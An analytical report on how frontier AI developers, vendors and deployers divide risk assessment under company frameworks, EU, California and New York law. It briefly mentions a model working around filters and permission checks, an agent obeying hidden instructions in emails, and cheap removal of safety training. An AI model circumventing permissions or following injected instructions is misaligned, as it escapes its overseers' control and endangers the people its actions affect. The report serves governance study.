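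Developers account for the customer in their estimates most directly when they sell different versions of a model to different people. Anthropic does this with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is less restricted and meant for vetted customers. A hospital's security team may need the model to write working attack code to test the hospital's defences, but the same request from an anonymous account is harder to justify.

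Anthropic has allowed safeguards to differ between users since October 2024. The safety policy it adopted that month required intensive attack testing for general access, but let the company rely on access controls and monitoring for sufficiently trusted users. In a plan from the same month, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes judging potential partners on their overall trustworthiness and on whether their use of the model is beneficial. This vetting is meant to compensate for the weaker safeguards.

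The earlier example shows how strict vetting has to be. Attackers make 20 attempts a year on the general product, and 5 per cent get past the safeguards, so one succeeds each year. Suppose looser safeguards would let 50 per cent through. If the same attackers sought access to the looser version, vetting would have to keep out 90 per cent of their attempts to hold successes at one a year. If it kept out 95 per cent, one attempt would succeed every two years.

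Stolen accounts weaken this protection. If attackers used a vetted customer's access key to make two more attempts a year, one more would succeed on average, raising the yearly total of successful attempts from 0.5 to 1.5. Criminals that Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks, so an estimate that covers only the customers who signed contracts is incomplete.

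Neither of Anthropic's two criteria shows whether a customer's own systems are safe. Irregular, which built the misconfigured cybersecurity tests, would presumably have met both because it was an established testing company with a beneficial purpose, but its test environment was connected to the internet. An electricity company could be equally trustworthy and still give an agent unintended permissions.

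Anthropic vets trusted users itself, but its current policy sets no minimum evidence that they must provide and does not require anyone to inspect their systems before or after granting access. The company could ask each customer for a list of the agent's permissions, a test of the emergency stop and notice of major changes, which would supply some of the missing evidence about sites. Each request would take the customer time, and Anthropic would need people who could judge the answers.

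OpenAI restricts its Astra model by subject. It required stronger safeguards for Astra because the model had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, according to its *Safety* page.

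OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce the risks of a "High" model sufficiently before deploying it, and those of a "Critical" model even during development, so the "Critical" label affects OpenAI's own work as well as its customers'. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and therefore decides how tightly the company restricts access. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

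Access tiers help most with deliberate misuse, because vetting can keep out malicious people. They do less to prevent mistakes, which trustworthy customers also make. A vetted electricity company with a less restricted model might run more useful tests of its defences, but it might also do more accidental damage if a test spread to the live network.

### The December 2025 grades

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They studied the twelve companies that had promised, around the time of the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, to publish a framework and had done so. They scored each framework against 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

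A score of zero meant that the framework did not mention a practice, 50 per cent meant that it covered the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 per cent meant that nothing could reasonably be added. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups and another did it for governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The table gives the scores of the nine companies compared above.

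| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
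| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% |

The median for all twelve was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing anything. Such a company would have scored lowest on analysing and evaluating risks, at 39 per cent. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they would tolerate.

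On risk modelling, Meta scored 41 per cent and xAI 31 per cent. The other ten companies scored between 4 and 29 per cent. Meta's scenarios include one in which a model breaks into a fully patched, well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. An electricity company could use that scenario to check which steps its own defences would interrupt, but it could not work out how likely the attack was, because Meta gives no probabilities.

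xAI's grades show how uneven a framework can be. It had the second-highest score for risk modelling but the lowest of the nine for treating risks. The company had also removed specific capability thresholds that appeared in an earlier draft.

The grades measure companies' written policies rather than their practices. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised to share test results. Conversely, a company with good private practices but a vague policy would get a lower grade than its practices deserve. AI Lab Watch, another assessor, considers a wider range of evidence and gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead.

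The researchers took their grading criteria from a 2025 proposal for bringing risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into AI. Siméon Campos, the proposal's lead author, also worked on the grading. Someone who doubted that AI companies could estimate probabilities as those industries do would give less weight to the low scores on risk analysis, but would still have reason to worry about the phrases that let companies avoid a firm commitment.

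Anthropic's policy has changed the most since the grading. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised the policy four times since. The new policy adds the Risk Reports and the Roadmap but drops a commitment that would probably have earned credit. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The 34 per cent score is therefore a poor guide to how version 3.4 would score.

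OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, the company announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the announcement came as OpenAI's models approached or crossed thresholds in the document, which largely dates from 2023.

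OpenAI published part of the replacement in September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those nuclear operators produce. The company was still working on a framework to make this a formal practice. The announcements on its Safety page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated statement of how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework.

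### Risk relative to competitors

Anthropic dropped its old commitment because of what it expects competitors to do. It argues that total risk depends on every frontier developer, and that if it paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

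OpenAI gives a similar reason for wanting common standards. Its leaders argue that shared rules would prevent cautious developers from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They say OpenAI's own pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. Safeguards can also take substantial computing power to run. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

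Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but worry about companies using it to justify releases. Anthropic's previous policy already had an escape clause that would have let the company weaken its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. If Anthropic had kept both this clause and its promise to pause, it would have had an incentive to argue that a new model added little risk even if it added a lot. Its own staff would have been making that argument about a product the company wanted to sell.

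The escape clause had also become broader. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. By the second version, it applied if a competitor would soon reach one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, version 3 replaces strong commitments that Anthropic could weaken with weaker commitments for future models, which Anthropic strengthens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

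Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they may also follow Anthropic in weakening them. Stelling and colleagues likewise warn that standards could weaken collectively if several companies measure themselves against one another. This is a version of the "boiling frog" dynamic that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

Marginal risks can also fail to add up to the total. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models with no effective safeguards. Attackers need only one of the models, and they cause 0.1 events a year, as in the earlier example with no safeguards. If one developer withdraws its model, the attackers switch to another and the risk stays the same. Each developer can therefore correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though this risk would disappear if all five withdrew their models.

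Anthropic's policy includes some protection against this. The company must report absolute risk and acknowledge when it is significant, even if Anthropic's own contribution is small. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on a comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, it must publish that comparison, explain how it affected the decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as the executives, must approve the report.

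Anthropic also promises to delay development, if necessary, in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic needs strong evidence about other companies to know that it is in either situation, and it admits that it will often lack enough information.

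Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an openly weaker promise to a stronger one that the company would not keep. They also think the Risk Reports make the reasoning easier to see, though Anthropic still chooses its own goals and judges its own progress. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should press harder for regulation.

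The comparison with competitors is most persuasive for misuse, where an attacker can replace one model with another. It is less persuasive for misalignment, because a misaligned model inside Anthropic is no less dangerous if OpenAI has one too. If five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe through their own internal model, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to about 3.9 per cent. That developer has removed almost its entire share of the risk, whatever the other four do. It could still argue that its safety research justified the extra percentage point, but it would have to estimate how much the research reduced the risk elsewhere.

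## How laws divide the work

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. Where a law applies, it binds a developer regardless of what competitors do. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, and each makes developers responsible for assessing the most severe risks. EU law also places duties on companies that build systems on those models and companies that use the systems.

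### Three roles under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act treats a model and the systems built on it separately. The company that develops a general-purpose model and sells it under its own name is the model's "provider", which in the electricity example means the frontier developer. The vendor is the provider of an AI system, the switching agent, and the electricity company is the deployer. If the agent belongs to the Act's "high-risk" category, which covers certain sensitive uses, the work divides like this:

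| Company | Legal role | What it must assess | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Systemic risks across the EU | Since August 2025 |
| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | From December 2027 |
| Electricity company | Deployer of a high-risk system | No risk estimate, but it must supervise the agent and report problems | From December 2027 |

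Systemic risks, as defined in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, are specific to the most advanced models' capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the supply chain. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can add models below the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

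Article 55 requires these developers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (RGPD, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The duty covers risks from a model's use as well as from its development and sale, so a developer must consider what happens at its customers' sites. The phrase "at Union level" also suggests that the developer should consider all those sites together. This partly gives developers the job of adding up risk across deployers, although each developer has to consider only its own models.

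The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

### From a scenario to a decision

Article 55 does not explain how to assess a risk. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one method. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

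A developer that signs the Code must always assess four risks:

- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. A regional blackout caused by an attacker using the switching agent clearly counts as a cyberattack, but one caused by a mistake is harder to classify. The developer could add accidental blackouts to the list, but might reasonably decide that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models, since a weaker model could also misread a fault record.

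For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, collects general evidence such as incident records and expert opinion, tests the model, and works out how the harm could come about. It decides for itself how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these steps should inform one another, so that, for example, the analysis of how an attack might unfold influences which tests the developer runs.

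The Code's central requirement for the next step, the estimate itself, is that "Signatories will estimate the probability and severity of harm for the systemic risk." This goes further than most of the company frameworks, which give no probabilities. But the developer can choose the format. It may give a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, a combination of phrases such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single score such as "moderate". Anthropic's "very low" and "low" would be acceptable formats, although a customer can't use them in a calculation.

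The requirement could become stricter without any change to the text, because developers must use "state-of-the-art" estimation methods, which the Code defines as those at the forefront of research, beyond best practice. If numerical methods like the one Murray and colleagues tested became reliable, a regulator could argue that a one-word risk estimate no longer met the requirement.

After making the estimate, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. Including risk estimates in these definitions is optional, so a developer could estimate the probability of a major cyberattack and then base its decision mainly on which capability tier the model had reached. It would still have to take the estimate into account, justify its tiers, and leave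 a safety margin for problems such as incomplete tests or safeguards that people bypass.

The Code sets no maximum probability. If the developer finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead, and may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from sale. Otherwise, it can proceed after sending its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Unlike the British system for nuclear power, the EU's lets the developer set the tolerable level of risk and decide whether to proceed, as well as estimate the risk, although the AI Office can challenge all three.

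The Code also reduces some duties for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one; for instance, the developer doesn't need an outside evaluation. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. A model that qualifies can become the reference for its successor if it has been through the full assessment. Small increases could therefore build up from one model to the next, which is the "boiling frog" problem that Ziosi and colleagues warn of.

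### What the developer must know about its customers

The Code applies to models rather than systems, but it requires the developer to consider how customers are likely to use the model. Its list of possible sources of risk includes access to critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, the number of business users and the vulnerability of the surroundings. The electricity company can measure several of these, for example by checking which circuit breakers the agent can reach and whether an engineer approves its orders.

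The developer's tests must also match the model's expected use. If the developer knows that customers plan to connect the model to control-room software, it should test the model with similar tools. It should do the same if companies already connect comparable models to such software, unless it can rule out a similar use of its own model.

This depends on what the developer knows. If the vendor buys access and never mentions circuit breakers, the developer may have no reason to test for them. The Code says that cooperating with downstream companies is important and suggests agreements to share information, but it does so in its introductory principles, not its commitments. The developer must monitor its model after release, but the Code lists methods such as user feedback and incident forms only as examples. So a developer could probably comply without asking every customer what it had connected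 to the model.

The developer also has to report its assumptions about how customers will use the model, and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its argument that the risk is acceptable. For example, it might assume that people approve all commands to industrial machinery. If many utilities then removed the approval step, the developer would have to update its report within a reasonable time of finding out. When the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

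### High-risk systems

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6 fundamental rights impact assessment* explains that the AI Act's high-risk category includes systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity. In July 2026 the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Systems used only for efficiency, automation or convenience no longer qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

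An agent that only schedules routine maintenance might therefore fall outside the category, but one that drafts switching orders is probably inside it, because a bad order could cut power to homes and hospitals. The vendor can describe its product as a time-saving tool, but that wouldn't change the consequences if the agent fails.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the residual risk is acceptable. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so the vendor's assessment would have to cover the blackout caused by an honest mistake, which the frontier developer might leave out.

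The vendor has only part of the evidence for such an estimate. It can measure how often the agent drafts a dangerous order, but a single estimate for all its customers would miss the differences between their sites. In the earlier example, those differences changed the rate of blackouts by a factor of 2,000.

The vendor also needs the frontier developer's evidence about the model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. The Omnibus adds fines for breaking this rule.

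The electricity company's own duties come from Article 26, and it can meet them without estimating the probability of a blackout. The company must follow the vendor's instructions, have competent people oversee the agent, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If the company has reason to think the agent presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the vendor and the authorities. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* adds that employers must inform affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

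Article 27 does require some deployers to make an assessment, but only of the effects on people's fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. The deployer must describe, among other things, the processes in which it will use the system (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*). That description would help in estimating the risk of a blackout, but Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, so the electricity company doesn't have to write one.

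The AI Act therefore doesn't require any company to estimate catastrophic risk in its capacity as a deployer. The nearest requirement is in a 2022 EU directive on the resilience of critical entities. Companies that governments have identified as critical, which can include electricity suppliers, must assess at least every four years the risks that could disrupt their essential services. A thorough assessment would include the switching agent, but the directive gives the company no right to the developer's test results, and an agent can change many times in four years.

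### Later dates and older systems

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union says it delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which made complying more expensive than expected.

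Until December 2027, then, the frontier developer has a duty to assess systemic risk, while the vendor has no duty under Article 9 to assess its switching agent. For some agents the gap will last longer. If the vendor sells the first copy of a design before the deadline, it can go on selling that design without meeting the high-risk requirements until it makes a significant change. An electricity company that bought the agent in 2029 could receive a product that no one had assessed under Article 9. (The exemption is shorter for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030.)

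Replacing the agent's model with a much more capable one would presumably be a significant change. A long series of small updates is harder to classify, even though the agent might behave very differently by the end.

The two assessments also go to different authorities. The AI Office supervises the frontier developer's model, while a national authority supervises the electricity company and the agent it gets from an unrelated vendor. Unless the authorities exchange information, neither will know both how strong the model's safeguards are and how the agent works in a control room.

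### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment.

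The EU's Code requires an estimate of probability and severity for each systemic risk. California's statute doesn't require a probability or prescribe a method. It lets the developer write its own procedure and can penalise the developer for not following it. A vague framework is therefore easier to comply with than a precise one, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague wording.

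SB 53 is more explicit than EU law about internal deployment. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer has given the office. They are exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders may never see them. The developer's framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight.

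In the EU, a developer must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the market. The European Commission says this can include internal use, for example when the model is essential to a service that the company provides to others. Using a model only to help the developer's researchers might not count. The Code requires lighter checks throughout a model's life, but California's summaries specifically cover the weeks or months when staff use a model that is not available outside the company.

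New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53, and like that law, it applies to large frontier developers and requires them to publish their safety frameworks. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

Neither state's law requires the electricity company to assess anything, and neither covers the vendor unless it trains its own frontier model. Companies that use AI in critical infrastructure may have duties under other laws, such as grid reliability rules, but neither state's law connects those duties to the developer's assessment.

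The federal government opposes the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Voluntary guidance on roles

Federal guidance gives infrastructure operators a larger role than these state laws do. In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published its *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which divides the work among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society and the public sector. It recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities, and that operators monitor how AI systems perform in their own facilities and share the results with developers.

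That division suits the switching agent, because the company that knows the site gives evidence to the company that knows the model. But the framework is voluntary and does not require anyone to combine the evidence into one estimate.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology took a similar approach in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft, published for comment in January 2025, extended the advice to more companies in the AI supply chain besides the original developers. The guidance is voluntary. It deals with deliberate misuse, so it is more useful for the grid attack than for the honest mistake.

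### Three ways to deal with modified models

All these arrangements become harder to apply when the vendor changes the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a change can raise the risk by making the model more capable or by weakening the original developer's safeguards. Either can happen unintentionally. A vendor that trained a model to find faults in electrical networks might also make it better at finding ways to attack them.

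Neither company is well placed to assess the result alone. The vendor may not know enough about the original model to recognise a new danger, and the frontier developer cannot predict every change its customers will make. Williams and colleagues compare three responses.

One option is to regulate the people and companies that modify models, for example by requiring them to test their versions for new dangerous abilities or to report risks and incidents. This puts the duty on whoever made the change, but many people and companies modify models, including individuals and small businesses. Rules for all of them would be difficult to enforce and could discourage useful work. A government could limit the rules to modifications likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level, but it would need a way to recognise those modifications.

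Another option is to make the original developer responsible for reducing the risks of modification. The developer could build safeguards that are harder to remove, or restrict what customers can change. Regulators would deal with a few well-resourced companies. But developers might ban harmless modifications to protect themselves, and some dangerous modifications would still get through. A regulator might have no power to act against the company that made them.

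Governments could also publish voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies, rather than adding new regulation. That would keep the rules simple but might not do enough to prevent serious harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance for everyone involved and include modification risks in any rules for the original developers. Governments should also monitor changes among the companies that modify models, and be ready to impose targeted duties on those that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. The recommendation covers only companies that modify a model, so it would not apply to an electricity company that used the vendor's agent unchanged, even if it had set up the permissions badly.

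The EU has adopted a similar combination. The Code requires developers to make their safeguards robust enough for the way they release a model. It mentions attacks that use fine-tuning. A company that modifies a model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the change is large.

### The one-third test

The legal question is whether a modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission chose computing power as the main indicator. The modifier generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

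If a company modifying a model with systemic risk doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the compute threshold for the modification is one third of 10^25 operations, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27 guidelines on the scope of obligations*. A company that passes the threshold with such a model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Its other duties, such as documenting training data, cover only the changes it made.

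Very few companies are likely to be affected. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. An invented example shows how far below it an ordinary vendor would be. Suppose the frontier developer used 10^26 operations to train the switching agent's model, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25. The model has 200 billion parameters, or weights, and the vendor fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens, or pieces of words, from grid records. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each parameter and token:

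*6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^7) = 6 × 10^19 operations*

The vendor would have to do more than 500,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. If the computing for the original training cost $300 million, then at the same price per operation, the vendor's fine-tuning would cost $180 and reaching the threshold would cost $100 million.

Such a small change could still have a large effect on the original worked example. Suppose the fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals so that 30 per cent of attempts get past the safeguards instead of 5 per cent, and its new knowledge of electrical networks raises the attackers' added chance of success from two percentage points to three. With 20 attempts a year and the same defences at the site, the result is:

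*20 × 0.3 × 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.045 events a year*

The expected loss from this version of the model rises from $10 million to $90 million a year, nine times the frontier developer's estimate, yet the vendor has none of the duties of a model provider.

Experiments have shown that safeguards can be cheap to remove. In *BadLlama*, which Williams and colleagues cite, Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and anyone could download its weights. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can add separate filters that a customer's fine-tuning does not touch, so the vendor's change might do less damage in that case.

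The one-third test can also cover changes that add little risk. A company that used 40 per cent of the original training computing power to teach a model more languages would exceed the threshold, even if the model became no better at helping attackers.

The Commission has practical reasons for using computing power. A company can calculate it before starting work, but would have to evaluate the finished model to apply the test that Hacker and colleagues prefer, which is whether risk has changed significantly. Most small businesses can also be sure that ordinary fine-tuning won't make them responsible for a frontier model. But computing power is a poor guide to risk. If a developer hosts the model, it could provide a better safeguard by repeating its refusal tests on each fine-tuned version, which would cost far less than a full assessment.

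The guidelines are not legally binding, and the European Commission says each case still needs its own assessment. In principle, the Commission could treat a modification that used little compute but removed a model's safeguards as a significant change, though a vendor that had read the guidelines would have little reason to expect this.

Measuring computing power also does not detect changes that involve no training. Someone could remove the engineer's approval step in a settings menu, a change that made blackouts 20 times as frequent in the earlier example.

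Article 25 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one, or if it gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Suppose the electricity company buys an agent for scheduling maintenance and then connects it to the circuit breakers. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company takes over the vendor's role and must make the risk estimate that Article 9 requires.

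In that situation, the Omnibus requires the vendor to provide technical documentation, explain the agent's known limitations and give the electricity company access for testing. However, the vendor has none of these duties if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. The company would then be legally responsible for the estimate but have no right under Article 25 to the vendor's evidence.

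## How evidence passes between developers and deployers

Even a legal right to the vendor's evidence would be of little use to the electricity company unless the parties had agreed what it should contain. For the switching agent, the frontier developer and the electricity company would each need to give the other roughly four kinds of information. The entries below are invented.

| Sender | Evidence | Example | What it helps to estimate |
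|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Tested capabilities | The model raises skilled attackers' chance of finding a damaging series of commands by two percentage points | The model's added help |
| Frontier developer | Safeguard failures | 50 of 1,000 test attempts got through | The chance of passing the safeguards |
| Frontier developer | Untested conditions | No tests of fine-tuned versions or of tasks longer than eight hours | Which figures are guesses |
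| Frontier developer | Conditions of use | Filters are on, and an engineer approves every order | When the other figures stop applying |
| Electricity company | Tools and permissions | The agent can open 40 breakers and reads outside emails | Site defences and damage |
| Electricity company | Volume | 10,000 draft orders a year | The number of honest mistakes |
| Electricity company | Local controls | The engineer caught 190 of 200 test orders | Site defences |
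| Electricity company | Incidents and near misses | The engineer stopped one dangerous draft, and two emails contained hidden instructions | The number of attempts and the rate of dangerous drafts |

The developer should send counts as well as percentages. If 50 of 1,000 attempts got past the safeguards, the true rate probably lies between 3.7 and 6.5 per cent. One success in 20 attempts is also 5 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 25 per cent.

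Near misses can be more useful to the developer than to the company that reports them. Suppose 1,000 companies each stop and report one dangerous draft a year, so the developer hears of about 19 a week. If a new version of the model doubled the rate, the reports would rise to about 38 a week and the developer would notice almost at once. A single company would see two dangerous drafts in a year instead of one, which could easily be chance.

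*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends such an exchange, as Barrett and colleagues did in 2022, but widens their rule for dividing the work. A party should take on a task if it has, or could develop, enough ability to act constructively, even if others know just as much. Under the wider rule, the vendor and the electricity company might both test whether the agent obeys instructions hidden in emails. Some duplication seems better than risking that nobody runs the test.

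### What a system card and a contract supply

Developers already publish part of this evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they now commonly publish a model card or system card with pre-release test results, basic facts about training, and the model's possible limitations.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card, for example, gives an upper bound on how often Mythos 5.1 worked around filters and permission checks when Anthropic's staff used it. The electricity company could start from that figure, but Anthropic's staff were doing different work, under Anthropic's monitoring. The card also can't cover an agent that a vendor builds after the card is published.

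Customers also need to know how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will, and that public reports of safety tests often lack detail. For example, a model that completes a task in 5 per cent of single attempts would complete it at least once in 20 independent attempts about 64 per cent of the time. If the vendor's agent retries automatically, the 64 per cent figure is the relevant one.

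NVIDIA's framework comes closer to stating conditions of use. In the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote, the company says its model cards record assumptions about a model's intended use, along with data from its risk evaluation, to help customers safely build the model into their own systems.

A contract can turn such assumptions into obligations. Anthropic's business customers accept its usage policy as part of their agreement, including the new rule that a qualified person must supervise agents that control hardware. The electricity company learns from this rule what it has to do, but not how much the risk rises if the supervisor is away from the desk for ten minutes. Anthropic also doesn't learn about near misses from a supervision rule alone.

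The electricity company may not have a contract with the frontier developer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces how information moves under the EU's AI Act, from the model's developer to the company that builds the system and then to the company that operates it. The paper is about hiring software, but the switching agent's supply chain has the same links, so the developer's failure rates reach the electricity company only if the vendor passes them on.

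*Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (2025) reports that a company acquiring a model often receives no details of how the developer built the model and assessed its risks. The company has to piece this information together from the developer's documents and public benchmarks. In the other direction, Ziosi and colleagues find that data on where organisations use frontier models are also limited, and that researchers often reconstruct them from surveys, public registries and voluntary reports.

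### Obstacles to sharing

Companies often have good reasons for withholding evidence. Trade secrecy mainly obscures how much help a model adds, because explaining how a developer brought out the model's full ability might reveal its training methods to competitors. *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler, 2022) proposed a drastic solution, which would require developers to give downstream companies the model itself for high-risk uses. Those companies could then test it without limit inside their own products, whereas with a programming interface they are restricted in what they can examine and must pay for every test.

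Engler expected developers to resist because they want to protect their intellectual property and keep charging for access. He also conceded that his proposal would do nothing to prevent malicious use and would probably make it slightly worse. For a frontier model, that is almost enough reason to reject the proposal. If 1,000 companies each held a copy and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of having it stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 63 per cent.

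The developer could instead run the electricity company's tests and return only the counts, but the company would then have to disclose realistic scenarios from its control room, which are also secret. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals to protect both sides with sealed computing environments, encrypted tests and contracts, but find that researchers have barely studied the problem.

Developers and deployers withhold details that would help attackers, which leaves gaps in two factors. A developer won't publish the requests that beat its filters, so customers may get no figure for the chance of passing the safeguards. The electricity company won't reveal which relays are unreliable, so the developer can't estimate the site's defences. In both cases the overall rate is much less sensitive than the details of how an attack succeeds. A table of failures by type of request would help an attacker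 far more than an overall figure of 5 per cent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to a governance template from nuclear security research, which calls for documentation that satisfies outsiders while protecting sensitive information.

Confidentiality between a developer and its customers mostly hides how many attacks have been attempted. A developer that has seen attacks on 12 utilities may have promised each of them secrecy, so a thirteenth could continue to believe that nobody wants to attack its grid. The developer could tell all its utility customers that 12 out of 300 had reported attacks, without naming them. That would be harder if it had only 15 such customers, because they could probably guess which ones had been attacked.

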